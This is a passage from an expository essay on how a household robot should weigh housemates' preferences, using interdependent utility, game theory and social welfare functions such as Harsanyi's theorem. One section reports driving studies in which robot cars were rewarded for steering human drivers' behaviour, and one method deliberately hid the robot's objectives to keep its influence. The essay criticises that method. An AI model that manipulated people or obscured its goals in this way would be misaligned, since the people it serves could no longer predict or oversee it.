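One remedy is to leave hostile preferences out of the sum. The economist John Harsanyi argued for this in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. Harsanyi defines the good of society in terms of what people want, but excludes preferences that come from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". A spiteful person's other preferences still count. He bases people's obligations to one another on general goodwill, which can never oblige anybody to help one person hurt another out of spite.

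This is convincing for sadism, but it is hard to say in general which preferences the robot should exclude. Harsanyi lists some but gives no test for identifying others, and he admits in a note that a satisfactory theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests would be a major step forward. Resentment is a doubtful item on his list. If the robot always helps Tom first, Rosa may resent it because the robot is treating her unfairly. Her complaint deserves an answer, and a robot that ignores all resentment could overlook it.

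Russell agrees that the designer may give malice no weight but is more hesitant about envy and pride, which may be essential to people's self-esteem. They are also hard to separate from caring. Suppose Tom's choices show that he gives Rosa's private well-being a fifth of the weight he gives his own. He may care 0.2 about her and feel no envy. Or he may care 0.5 and have an envy of 0.25, because his utility would then be

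$$U_2 = 1.25\,w_2 + 0.25\,w_1 = 1.25\,(w_2 + 0.2\,w_1)$$

which ranks every outcome in the same order. The robot cannot tell the two apart from what Tom chooses. But if it deletes the envy, it should give his concern for Rosa a weight of 0.2 in one case and 0.5 in the other.

Excluding hostile preferences also fails to prevent double counting, because affection stays in the sum. Counting only private well-being removes both problems. The four housemates then have equal weights, Rosa and Tom get 45 minutes each, and the robot does not need to determine whether Tom is mildly fond of Rosa or very fond of her and also envious.

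An example from Sen and Williams suggests a reason for drawing the line there. Mr A does not want to read a certain book, and wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. Sen and Williams argue that the second wish need not matter more morally just because it is stronger, since it concerns her reading and not his. The same reasoning applies to friendly wishes. If Mr A strongly wanted Ms B to enjoy the book, that would not obviously give her a better claim to it than a reader whose enjoyment nobody else cared about.

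The main objection to counting only private well-being is that caring about other people is part of a good life. Suppose Tom is in hospital and Rosa is very worried about him. A robot that counts only private well-being would treat her toothache but place no value on relieving her worry, which may be much worse. Sen and Williams complain that utilitarianism neglects people's attachments and treats people merely as places where utility occurs, like petrol tanks in a study of national fuel consumption. Adding the term $aU_2$ would hardly satisfy them, since it still values Rosa's attachment to Tom only by the utility the attachment produces, but leaving the term out ignores the attachment altogether.

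The reply is that Rosa wants Tom to recover, and the robot already counts his recovery in full. Harsanyi similarly points out that people give a friend a present mainly to please the friend, and their own pleasure is secondary. The robot also counts what the friendship adds to Rosa's daily life. It leaves out only the extra claim that Tom would have because someone loves him, which a lonely patient in the next bed would lack.

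This answer works well for Rosa's wishes but less well for her feelings. Worry is unpleasant whatever it is about, and two worried relatives suffer more than one. Someone who measures utility by pleasure and pain, as in version 2.0, would say that Tom's illness and Rosa's distress are different things, and that the robot counts each once. But an envious person's distress is equally real, so anyone who takes this position has to count envy as well.

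A reasonable compromise is for a household robot to ignore people's feelings about one another when it decides who gets its time, but take account of them when it decides how to comfort someone. Rosa's worry about Tom is then a reason to ring the hospital so that she can hear how he is, which takes nothing away from him, but not a reason to put him ahead of the patient in the next bed.

The robot should also be careful about helping Tom in Rosa's place. Russell notes that some economists explain altruism partly by the "warm glow" the giver feels. If Rosa enjoys taking Tom his soup and the robot takes it instead, Tom still gets the soup but Rosa loses that enjoyment.

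### What a robot could measure

The robot has to know how strong Rosa's feelings about Tom are before it can leave them out. Research on couples shows why this is difficult. Partners tend to report similar satisfaction with life, and *I Can't Smile Without You* (Powdthavee, 2008) considers three possible reasons: happy people may marry other happy people, partners share the same surroundings, or one partner's well-being may spill over to the other. Only spillover resembles the $a$ and $b$ in the model.

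Powdthavee used the British Household Panel Survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, and found that partners' satisfaction moved together even after removing whatever is constant about a person, such as a cheerful temperament. The journal version, *I can't smile without you* (2009), used ten rounds of the survey and a statistical method that corrects for influences common to both partners and for errors in how people report their satisfaction. It found a positive and statistically significant spillover from one partner's satisfaction to the other's, for both men and women. *Do we transmit our long-term happiness?* followed 4,162 British couples for six years and found that each spouse's satisfaction in one year helped to predict how the other's changed by the next.

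These studies are fairly good evidence that well-being spills over between partners, but weaker evidence that this happens because they care about each other. A husband who becomes happier may also be better company and do more of the housework, which would improve his wife's private well-being even if she did not care how he felt. A designer could use an average from couples as a first guess, as the Wellnet does with medical statistics. But Rosa and Tom are housemates, and for the robot the difference between 0.5 and 0.2 matters more than the average.

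The robot could ask Rosa how satisfied she is. Her answer would probably include her feelings about Tom, so it would be closer to $U_1$ than to $w_1$. If the robot knows $a$, it can work backwards:

$$w_1 = U_1 - aU_2 = 13.33 - 0.5 \times 6.67 = 10$$

If the robot wrongly believes that $a$ is 0.3, it gets 11.33 and overestimates how well Rosa's own life is going. Vital signs reflect private well-being more closely, but worry can also raise a person's blood pressure.

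Rosa's choices can help the robot estimate $a$. In both versions of the model, she will give up one unit of private well-being if Tom gains more than $1/a$ units. If she regularly lets him have the robot when he would gain more than twice what she loses, and keeps it otherwise, $a$ is about 0.5. The robot can make this estimate only if it already has measures of both people's private well-being on a common scale.

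The timing of news could help the robot separate caring from shared circumstances. Tom's music keeps Rosa awake whether or not she knows who is playing it, but his illness can worry her only once she has heard about it. If he falls ill while she is away and her mood drops on the day a neighbour tells her, the robot has some evidence that she cares. The robot should not withhold the news to run this test. The test also detects only what Rosa feels, so it could miss her caring if she wants Tom to be well but doesn't tend to worry.

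## Using game theory to predict how people respond

If the robot had modelled Tom as a player in a game, with aims of his own, it could have foreseen that he would follow its mopping into the evening. The players in a game are the people or machines whose choices affect the result. A strategy is a player's plan of action. For a single decision, it can be one action, such as cleaning the kitchen. In a stochastic game, it is a rule for choosing an action in every state. A payoff is the utility a player gets from a combination of strategies. Let $u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$ be player $i$'s payoff when $i$ plays $s_i$ and the other players play the strategies $s_{-i}$.

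In a Nash equilibrium everyone plays a best response, the strategy with the highest payoff given what the others do, so no single player gains by departing alone:

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every strategy } s_i$$

The condition concerns one player at a time. Two players who changed their strategies together might still both do better.

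In that definition nobody sees what the others have chosen before choosing. A household robot often acts first, and people come home to find what it has done. The leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, fits this better: the leader commits to an action and the follower then plays a best response to it. In the notation of Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, slightly simplified, a robot that leads one person chooses

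$$a_R^* = \arg\max_{a_R} R_R\big(a_R,\, a_H^*(a_R)\big), \qquad a_H^*(a_R) = \arg\max_{a_H} R_H(a_R, a_H)$$

For each action $a_R$ it could take, the robot works out the person's best response $a_H^*(a_R)$, then picks the action whose result gives it the highest utility. With two housemates, there are two followers, who also respond to each other. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) defines this as a game in which the leader commits publicly and the followers reach a Nash equilibrium among themselves.

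In the formula, $R_H$ describes what the person wants, and the robot needs it to predict what the person will do. $R_R$ is the robot's own objective, which the designer chooses. Game theory therefore predicts what people will do, but does not determine whose welfare counts. Kuipers, in *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, calls the definition of the utility function the crux of any such model. He writes that the function could in principle count everyone's welfare equally, but that researchers usually define it as the agent's own reward.

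### The half-cleaned kitchen

A clean kitchen is worth 6 to Rosa and 6 to Tom. Cleaning it costs 4 in effort, or 2 each if they share the work. For now, assume that each cares only about their own payoff. The table gives Rosa's payoff first:

| | Tom cleans | Tom leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rosa cleans** | 4, 4 | 2, 6 |
| **Rosa leaves it** | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |

If Tom cleans, Rosa does better by not cleaning (6 against 4). If he doesn't, she does better by cleaning (2 against 0). The same holds for Tom, so there are two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which each player settles on one definite action. In both, one person cleans, the other doesn't, and total welfare is 8.

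The robot can do half the job while they are out. A half-clean kitchen is worth 3 to each of them. Finishing it still takes 3.5 in effort, or 1.75 each if shared, because most of the work is in fetching the bucket, moving the chairs and waiting for the floor to dry. Suppose the robot adds up the two payoffs, which is one of several possible rules for weighting people. It has noticed that one housemate always cleans. If it assumes this will continue, it predicts a total of 6 + 6 − 3.5 = 8.5, which is better than 8, so it goes ahead.

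But the robot's help has changed the game:

| | Tom finishes | Tom leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rosa finishes** | 4.25, 4.25 | 2.5, 6 |
| **Rosa leaves it** | 6, 2.5 | 3, 3 |

Leaving it is now Rosa's best choice whatever Tom does, since 6 is more than 4.25 and 3 is more than 2.5. It is Tom's best choice too. The kitchen stays half clean and the total is 6, so two hours of free help have made the household worse off. As with the mopping, the robot mistakenly treated a choice as a fixed habit.

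Rosa and Tom would both prefer to finish the job together, which would give them 4.25 each instead of 3. Their situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. Kuipers uses it to warn that maximising self-centred utility can easily end badly for everyone. He adds that a rule against certain actions can turn the dilemma into a different game with an obvious solution. A house rule that Rosa and Tom finish together, whatever the robot has started, would do this.

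The robot could also do a different half of the job. Someone will finish alone only if the remaining effort is less than 3, the difference in value between a clean kitchen and a half-clean one. If the robot fetches the bucket, moves the chairs and leaves work that takes an effort of only 2, one person finishes it and the total is 10. The result depends on how much effort the robot leaves for people, which a designer who looks only at how clean the kitchen is would miss.

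The same prediction can lead robots with different goals to opposite decisions. Suppose Rosa is the one who always cleans. If the robot holds back, she gets 2 and Tom gets 6, and if it half-cleans, they get 3 each. A robot that maximises the total payoff holds back. A robot that serves only Rosa half-cleans, and so does one that maximises the payoff of whoever is worse off.

### Which equilibrium?

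The kitchen game without the robot has a third equilibrium, called a mixed equilibrium, in which Rosa and Tom each clean at random half the time. If Tom does this, Rosa expects 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 from cleaning and 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3 from not cleaning, so she has no reason to change, and neither does he. This can describe a real household even if nobody randomises on purpose, as long as neither person can tell what the other will do on a given day.

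In this equilibrium the total is only 6, because on a quarter of days neither person cleans the kitchen. The total is also 6 if the robot cleans half of it, so the robot no longer has a reason to hold back. If a half-clean kitchen were worth 3.2 to each person, they would still not finish it, and the total would be 6.4. Helping would then be better than the mixed equilibrium but worse than a pure one, which gives 8. Whether the robot should hold back therefore depends on which equilibrium the household is in, and Nash's definition does not determine that.

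The robot can often tell which equilibrium the household is in by watching. If Rosa has cleaned alone on four days in a row, the household is probably not mixing, because the chance of that in the mixed equilibrium is 1 in 256. The housemates might also take turns, which gives a total of 8 every day and an average of 4 each. Keeping a rota may be the most useful thing the robot can do for this kitchen, because a household stuck in the mixed equilibrium could switch to taking turns if the robot announced whose turn it was. If Tom expects Rosa to follow the announcement, his best response is to follow it too.

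Researchers often avoid the problem through the assumptions they make. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* requires the followers' game to be "strongly monotone", a mathematical condition that leaves it with only one equilibrium. The kitchen game has three equilibria, so the method's guarantees do not cover it. A related convention applies when a follower has several equally good responses. It assumes the follower picks the one that is best for the leader, which *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. A robot that made the same optimistic assumption about equilibria would expect 8 from holding back, even in a household that gets 6. The designer of a household robot should probably check the worst equilibrium as well as the best.

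### Payoffs the robot does not know

The predicted total of 6 depends on a narrow margin. The effort of finishing counts as 3.5, and anything under 3 would have reversed the prediction. The robot cannot observe effort directly, and Rosa and Tom may have reason to exaggerate it if asked.

The usual repair is a Bayesian game. Each player has a type, which stands for private information such as how much they dislike mopping. The others assign probabilities to the possible types, and everyone maximises their expected payoff given those probabilities. In the simplest case only the robot is uncertain. Say finishing costs either 3.5 or 2.5, and the housemates know which. At 2.5, one of them will finish the job in a pure equilibrium and the total is 9.5. If $p$ is the probability of the lower cost, half-cleaning is better than holding back (again assuming a pure equilibrium) when

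$$9.5p + 6(1-p) > 8$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 0.57.

How much the housemates care about each other is also unknown, and it matters a lot. In Russell's version of interdependent utility, Rosa adds a fraction $a$ of Tom's payoff to her own. If Tom leaves the half-clean kitchen, finishing it is worth $2.5 + 6a$ to her and leaving it is worth $3 + 3a$, so she finishes if $a$ is above 1/6. With the value of 0.5 from the earlier examples, she would finish, and the robot's naive prediction of 8.5 would be right. The trap arises when two people are nearly indifferent to each other, and a robot that assumed every household was like that would hold back too often.

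### People who do not play equilibrium strategies

Even if the robot knows everyone's payoffs, people make mistakes. A common model of this is a noisy best response, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta u(a')}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If Rosa expects Tom to leave the half-clean kitchen, finishing it gives her 2.5 and leaving it gives 3. With $\beta = 1$ she finishes 38% of the time, and with $\beta = 4$ only 12%. If $\beta$ is 0, she chooses at random. The model makes big mistakes rarer than small ones, which seems right for chores. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) builds a similar noisy rule into a leader-follower game, so that the car plans for a range of responses from the human driver instead of a single perfect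 one.

People may also reason only a few steps ahead. In models of limited depth, a level-0 person follows a simple habit, such as leaving the kitchen alone. A level-1 person plays the best response to level 0, and a level-2 person plays the best response to level 1. In the kitchen without the robot, a level-1 person cleans and a level-2 person doesn't. Two level-1 housemates therefore both clean, for a total of 8. Two level-2 housemates each wait for the other to clean, for a total of 0, which is worse than any equilibrium even though they reason one step further than the level-1 pair.

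After the robot has half-cleaned the kitchen, people at every level of reasoning leave it alone, because that is the best choice whatever the other person does. The prediction of 6 therefore does not require Rosa to predict Tom. It is more robust in this respect than the prediction of 8 for a robot that holds back, which requires the two of them to have coordinated somehow. It could still be wrong if the payoffs are wrong or if people sometimes clean for no good reason.

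### The cost of computing

The number of joint actions multiplies with every person added, and a leader also has to solve the followers' game again for each action it considers. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes this nesting of one optimisation inside another as a source of additional complexity. This is a serious problem for a car, which has to decide in a fraction of a second. It matters less for a household robot that has all afternoon to plan its work in the kitchen, but the same robot faces the car's difficulty when two people are walking towards it in a corridor.

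One way to reduce the computation is to find a potential function, which changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff when that player alone changes strategy. The robot can then find an equilibrium by maximising one function instead of solving everyone's problem separately. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, a Bayesian game between agents with uncertain intentions has a potential function, and reports that its method plans in real time.

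The potential is useful for predicting what Rosa and Tom will do, but it does not measure their welfare and would be a terrible objective for the robot. If we set the potential at 0 when both leave the half-clean kitchen as it is, it falls to −0.5 when Rosa finishes alone, because her payoff drops by 0.5. If Tom then joins in, his payoff drops by 1.75 and the potential falls to −2.25. The potential is highest when both leave the kitchen as it is, which is also when total welfare is lowest.

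### Automated cars and human drivers

Much of the experimental work on planning around people concerns automated cars. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) noted that such cars usually predicted where other drivers would go and then kept out of their way, which made the cars defensive. They treated the interaction as a game in which the car moves first. To learn what drivers want, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain a person's observed behaviour. The car then chose its plan on the assumption that the driver would respond in whatever way maximised that reward.

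The researchers gave the car an extra reward for having some effect on the driver, such as slowing her down, and let it work out how. To slow her down, it merged in front of her. To make a driver change lanes, it blocked two of the three lanes, and to make one go first at an intersection, it backed up slightly. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals. In a simulator, ten licensed drivers responded as intended significantly more often than when the car lacked the extra reward, although their behaviour did not match the model exactly. The experiment is small, but it suggests that a rough model of a person can be good enough for choosing actions.

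*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to drivers whose preferences the car does not know. The car can test another driver, for example by inching forward at an intersection to see how they react. This worked significantly better than learning by watching alone. A household robot could similarly half-clean the kitchen once or twice to see whether anyone finishes it. In the example, each trial lowers welfare by at most 2, which is a small loss if the robot will face the same choice every day for a year.

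Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, asked how much drivers care about one another. They used social value orientation, a measure from psychology that describes a person's concern for others as an angle $\varphi$:

$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi_1)\, r_1 + \sin(\varphi_1)\, r_2$$

Here $r_1$ is the driver's own reward, $r_2$ is the other driver's, and $g_1$ is what the driver maximises. A driver with an angle of 0° is selfish, one with 45° gives both rewards equal weight, and one with −45° is competitive. Dividing $g_1$ by $\cos(\varphi_1)$ gives $r_1 + \tan(\varphi_1)\, r_2$, so the tangent of the angle is the $a$ in the housemates' model. Rosa's $a$ of 0.5 corresponds to about 27°, and the threshold of 1/6 for whether anyone finishes the kitchen corresponds to about 9.5°.

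Schwarting and colleagues preferred a Nash equilibrium to a leader-follower game because in traffic it is often unclear who leads. One way to find such an equilibrium is to have the players take turns revising their plans, each choosing a best response to the other's latest plan, until neither plan changes. This can take too many steps, so the researchers rewrote the drivers' separate problems as a single optimisation.

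They tested the predictions on 92 merges by human drivers on a Californian highway. The baseline treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Modelling the merge as a game between selfish drivers reduced the error (the mean squared distance between predicted and actual positions) by only about 5%. Using the best fixed angle for each interaction reduced it by 18%, and re-estimating the angle as the cars moved reduced it by 25%. Most of the improvement therefore came from modelling what the drivers wanted more accurately, rather than from the equilibrium by itself.

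It is less clear that the angle measures concern for others. In one merge, a driver's estimated angle indicated selfishness while she kept the gap closed, became more prosocial when she dropped back, and indicated selfishness again once the other car was in. A person's character does not change twice in a few seconds, so the angle may mostly record whether a driver is yielding at that moment. That helps predict the next second of her driving but is of little use for predicting how she will behave next week. The estimates were also informative only while the cars were affecting each other. A household robot would likewise learn nothing about Rosa's concern for Tom from chores that affect only her.

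Over repeated encounters, people learn. Sagheb and colleagues had a car that leads a Stackelberg game meet the same people 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The researchers rewarded the car for slowing people down without a collision, while the people earned points for getting ahead. Forty-five participants took part online, choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass, and ten drove a simulator, after practising until they were good at it. At first the car often got people to yield. By the last encounter the online participants passed it significantly more often and the drivers in the simulator got significantly further. (The exception was the roundabout online, where people had rarely yielded in the first place.)

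The car experiment provides data on the same problem as the example of Tom and the mopping. The car's model accounted for people responding to its plan, but not for them coming to expect the plan and acting on that. Sagheb and colleagues propose making the robot harder to predict, and one of their three methods deliberately keeps people uncertain about its objectives. They report that unpredictable robots were better at keeping their influence over people, including in a test with a delivery drone that crossed people's paths 25 times.

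That remedy would be bad for a household robot, because people who live with it need to be able to predict what it will do. It may also be unnecessary. In the driving study, the car's objective was to make people go slowly and they wanted to go fast, so they had good reason to learn how to get round it. Rosa has no reason to evade a robot whose goal is to give her a clean kitchen. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) studies a situation closer to hers. It examines how well people who repeatedly meet an automated car at a junction can infer whether it will yield.

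### Several people at once

In the experiments by Sadigh and Sagheb and their colleagues, each person had only the robot to respond to. The kitchen trap arises because two people respond to each other as well as to the robot.

Traffic is the closest example at a larger scale. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of this research, describes traffic in which every human driver takes the quickest road available. This can lead to a good equilibrium or a very bad one. If some automated cars take a longer route, they can move the traffic to a better equilibrium. In simulations, this reduced the average travel delay to a quarter of its level in the worst selfish equilibrium. This supports the idea that a robot can help a group by changing which equilibrium the group is in, as with the rota. But the simulated drivers were anonymous and cared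 only about their own time, which makes them easier to model than a family.

A model that includes a person's concern for several others must also specify how much that person cares about each of them. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) models each driver as weighing their own reward against an average of their neighbours' rewards. This is reasonable on a motorway, but in a house it would mean that Rosa cares as much about the lodger as about Tom.

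Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly added methods that could handle several people, rather than new evidence about how they behave around a robot. The algorithm in *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* looks for an approximate solution in which no follower could gain more than a small amount, the tolerance, by changing what they do. The tolerance can change the robot's prediction. With a tolerance of 0.5, the half-clean kitchen has an approximate equilibrium in which Rosa finishes the job alone, since she loses exactly 0.5 by doing so. The robot could then predict 8.5 again.

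*Efficiently Solving Mixed-Hierarchy Games with Quasi-Policy Approximations* (2026) covers games in which some players choose before others while the rest choose simultaneously. Its players are robots, but households have the same structure. If Rosa leaves for work before Tom gets up, she in effect moves first. She leaves the kitchen dirty, and Tom's best response is to clean it. This order of moves rules out the other two equilibria, so a robot that knows who leaves first may not need to work out which equilibrium they are in.

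Who moves first can change, however. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) includes simulated drivers who respond to the robot at first and later start to move before it. In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025), the robot keeps an estimate of whether the person is leading or following. Tom might lead in the kitchen by announcing at breakfast that he will be out all day.

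Whoever moves first gets 6, and the other person gets 2. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies artificial agents whose leader can change at each step. If Rosa and Tom took turns moving first, each would average 4.

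## Combining several people's utilities into one objective

If a robot gives Rosa and Tom 45 minutes each because this maximises the sum of their private well-being, its objective counts one unit of her well-being the same as one unit of his. Economists and philosophers call this an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains more from an action than another loses. A nurse easily makes such a comparison when she lets one patient's tea go cold to attend to another's chest pain, but the robot's designer has to turn such judgements into numbers.

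The first version of the Utilibot already has a common scale for bodily danger, because its two ends, death and optimal vital signs, are the same for everyone. The designer can use medical statistics to place conditions in between, giving the same number to any two that carry the same risk of death. The robot can then compare Rosa's stroke with Tom's fever without knowing how either of them feels.

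Happiness has no such fixed points. Expected utility theory lets us measure one person's preferences by asking about gambles. Suppose a dirty house is worth 0 to Rosa and a clean one 10. If she is indifferent between a house that is clean only downstairs and a gamble with a 60% chance of a clean house and a 40% chance of a dirty one, the clean downstairs is worth 6. But the 0 and the 10 were arbitrary. If two utility functions represent the same preferences, we can turn one into the other by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant, which *Measure of Morality* (2025) calls a positive affine transformation. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Rosa's scale could run from 0 to 30 and predict the same choices, so we cannot tell from her choices whether a clean house matters more to her than to Tom. The questionnaire in version 2.0 has a similar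 problem, because two people who both answer "7 out of 10" may not mean the same thing by it.

One remedy is to rescale each person's utility so that it runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. This treats people alike in the sense that everyone's scale has the same range, but it also counts everyone's worst outcome as equally bad, even if the worst the robot can do to Tom is bring him lukewarm tea and the worst it can do to Rosa is make her fall. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) derives a unique set of weights for people's utilities from their preferences alone. That is useful when the designer has no other information, but preferences alone don't reveal how strongly a person feels. The robot needs other evidence for that, such as what a fall does to most people of Rosa's age, and the designer has to judge how much that evidence proves.

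### Four rules

A social welfare function turns several people's utilities into one number to maximise. With $U_1$ for Rosa and $U_2$ for Tom, four common ones are

$$\text{sum: } U_1 + U_2 \qquad \text{weighted sum: } w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$$

$$\text{minimum: } \min(U_1, U_2) \qquad \text{Nash product: } (U_1 - d_1)(U_2 - d_2)$$

In the Nash product, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the fallbacks, the utility each person would have without the robot's help. The idea comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, and *Quantifying Inefficiency* credits Kaneko and Nakamura with defining the social welfare function in 1979.

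Suppose the robot can follow one of three plans for the evening, and both people have a fallback utility of zero. The utilities measure only private well-being, so affection and envy do not distort the totals.

| Plan | Rosa | Tom | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 1 | **12** | 1 | 11 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | **5** | 25 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 11 | 4 | **28** |

A has the highest sum, B the highest minimum and C the highest product. The change in the product depends on the proportional change in each person's utility. Going from B to C multiplies Rosa's utility by 1.4 and Tom's by 0.8, which raises the product by 12%. Going from C to A would lower the product, because Tom's utility would fall to a quarter of its value while Rosa's would less than double.

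Multiplying Tom's scale by three changes nothing about what he would choose, but the plans become (11, 3), (5, 15) and (7, 12). Their sums are 14, 20 and 19, so B now has the highest sum. The plan with the highest minimum also changes, from B to C. C still has the highest product, because all three products have tripled.

This makes the product attractive to a designer who cannot compare one person's utility with another's. But if Tom's numbers tripled because he was in three times as much pain, the product's ranking of the plans would still not change. The designer also has to know each person's fallback, which is the utility they would get without the robot. If Tom's fallback were 3, plan A would leave him worse off than having no robot, and B would beat C by 5 × 2 = 10 to 7 × 1 = 7.

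Plan A has the highest weighted sum of utilities if Tom's weight is less than 4/3 of Rosa's, plan B if it is more than twice hers, and plan C if it is in between. Tripling all of Tom's utilities has the same effect as tripling his weight, so the weights can't be interpreted until the designer has fixed the scale of each person's utilities.

None of the rules would choose a fourth plan worth (6, 3), because C is better for both people. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is better for one person without being worse for another. A, B and C all pass this test. The test is weak, as Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, because a policy that maximises only one person's utility passes it, though two owners would be unlikely to agree to that policy.

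Critch proves that if the robot may choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities. For example, a plan worth (8, 2) is not Pareto-optimal, and no weights favour it. None of the plans A, B and C is better for both people, but tossing a coin between A and C is, since it gives Rosa an expected 9 and Tom 2.5.

### Harsanyi's theorem

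In 1955 Harsanyi published an argument for the weighted sum that does not assume utilitarianism. The planner in his theorem is anyone who chooses on behalf of a group, and here it can be the robot. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility.
2. The planner also ranks them by expected utility, using some utility function $W$ of its own.
3. If every person is indifferent between two prospects, the planner is indifferent too.

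It follows that $W = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + c$, where $c$ is a constant. To ensure that the weights are positive, the third premise must also say that if someone prefers a prospect and nobody prefers the alternative, the planner prefers that prospect too. The version in *Measure of Morality* also assumes that every combination of utilities occurs in some possible state of society. No real house offers every combination. The theorem holds without that assumption, but more than one set of weights may then fit.

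Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), and later writers supplied several others. The main idea is simple enough to show with the two bedrooms, where a clean room is worth 10 to its owner and nothing to the other person. Let the robot's utility be 0 for cleaning neither room, $10w_1$ for cleaning Rosa's and $10w_2$ for cleaning Tom's. Suppose it could also dust both rooms, which is worth 3 to Rosa and 4 to Tom. Compare this with a lottery that gives a 30% chance of cleaning Rosa's room, a 40% chance of cleaning Tom's and a 30% chance of cleaning neither. Rosa expects 3 from the lottery and Tom expects 4, so both are indifferent between the lottery and the dusting. By the third premise the robot must be indifferent as well. By the second, its utility for the lottery is

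$$0.3 \times 10w_1 + 0.4 \times 10w_2 = 3w_1 + 4w_2$$

which must therefore be its utility for the dusting. This is the weighted sum of 3 and 4.

The theorem creates a problem for anyone who prefers the minimum or the product. Suppose a robot scores each final outcome by the minimum and then takes the expected value. It can toss a coin to decide whether to clean Rosa's room or Tom's, or it can give both rooms a quick wipe that is worth 1 to each of them. The toss scores 0, because one person gets 0 however the coin lands, and the wipe scores 1. The robot therefore wipes both rooms, although Rosa and Tom would each expect 5 from the toss. It would make the same choice using the product. The designer can avoid this by applying the minimum or the product to people's expected utilities instead, but the robot then ranks the coin toss above both of its possible results, which the second premise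 rules out.

The premises do not determine the weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that a version of the theorem for large populations cannot guarantee everyone an equal weight unless the sizes of the utility numbers are meaningful. This is again the problem of interpersonal comparison. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights, but needs additional assumptions.

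### Fair chances

Much of the debate about the theorem concerns fairness. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists a 1967 paper by the economist Peter Diamond among the contributions. Diamond criticises the second premise. As in the earlier bedroom example, a robot that gives Rosa and Tom equal weights has no reason to toss a coin, but many people would say it should, because that gives both of them a chance.

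A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the chance is worth nothing once the coin has landed, since one person still has a dirty room. The defender can also object that a robot that values a toss above either result would never clean anything. If the coin comes up for Rosa, the robot compares cleaning her room with tossing again and prefers to toss again, and the same happens after every toss.

The robot can escape this loop by including a record of the toss in the state, much as the robot with the television remote needed a record of who had it the day before. "Rosa's room, after a fair toss" then becomes a different outcome from "Rosa's room, without a toss", and the robot can give the first a higher utility without violating the second premise. However, Rosa and Tom care only about their own rooms, so each of them is indifferent between the two outcomes. If the robot prefers one, it violates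 the third premise. Diamond's objection therefore still applies for anyone who thinks a fair procedure is valuable even when nobody minds an unfair one.

The disagreement matters less for a household robot, because real people usually care how the robot treats them, so their utilities include that treatment. Most chores also recur, and if a second clean day in a row is worth less to Rosa than the first, taking turns already gives a higher ordinary sum of utilities.

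### Do the numbers measure well-being?

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark accept the mathematics of the theorem but deny that it supports utilitarianism. The utilities in the premises are numbers that represent choices between gambles. Suppose someone could measure well-being directly and found that Rosa and Tom are both cautious about it, each choosing the gamble with the highest expected square root of well-being. One plan gives Rosa 100 units of well-being and Tom 0, and another gives them 36 each. Total well-being is 100 under the first plan and 72 under the second. The utilities are the square roots, so they add up to 10 under the first and 12 under the second, and a robot that follows Harsanyi with equal weights chooses the second. That plan may well be better, but a utilitarian, who wants the most total well-being, would have to choose the first.

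*A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2016) defends Harsanyi. The square-root example assumes that well-being is already an exact quantity that we can compare with utility. Greaves argues that the word "well-being" does not pick out one precise quantity, so there is no further fact that could make Harsanyi's numbers wrong. If she is right, Harsanyi has done as much to defend utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask.

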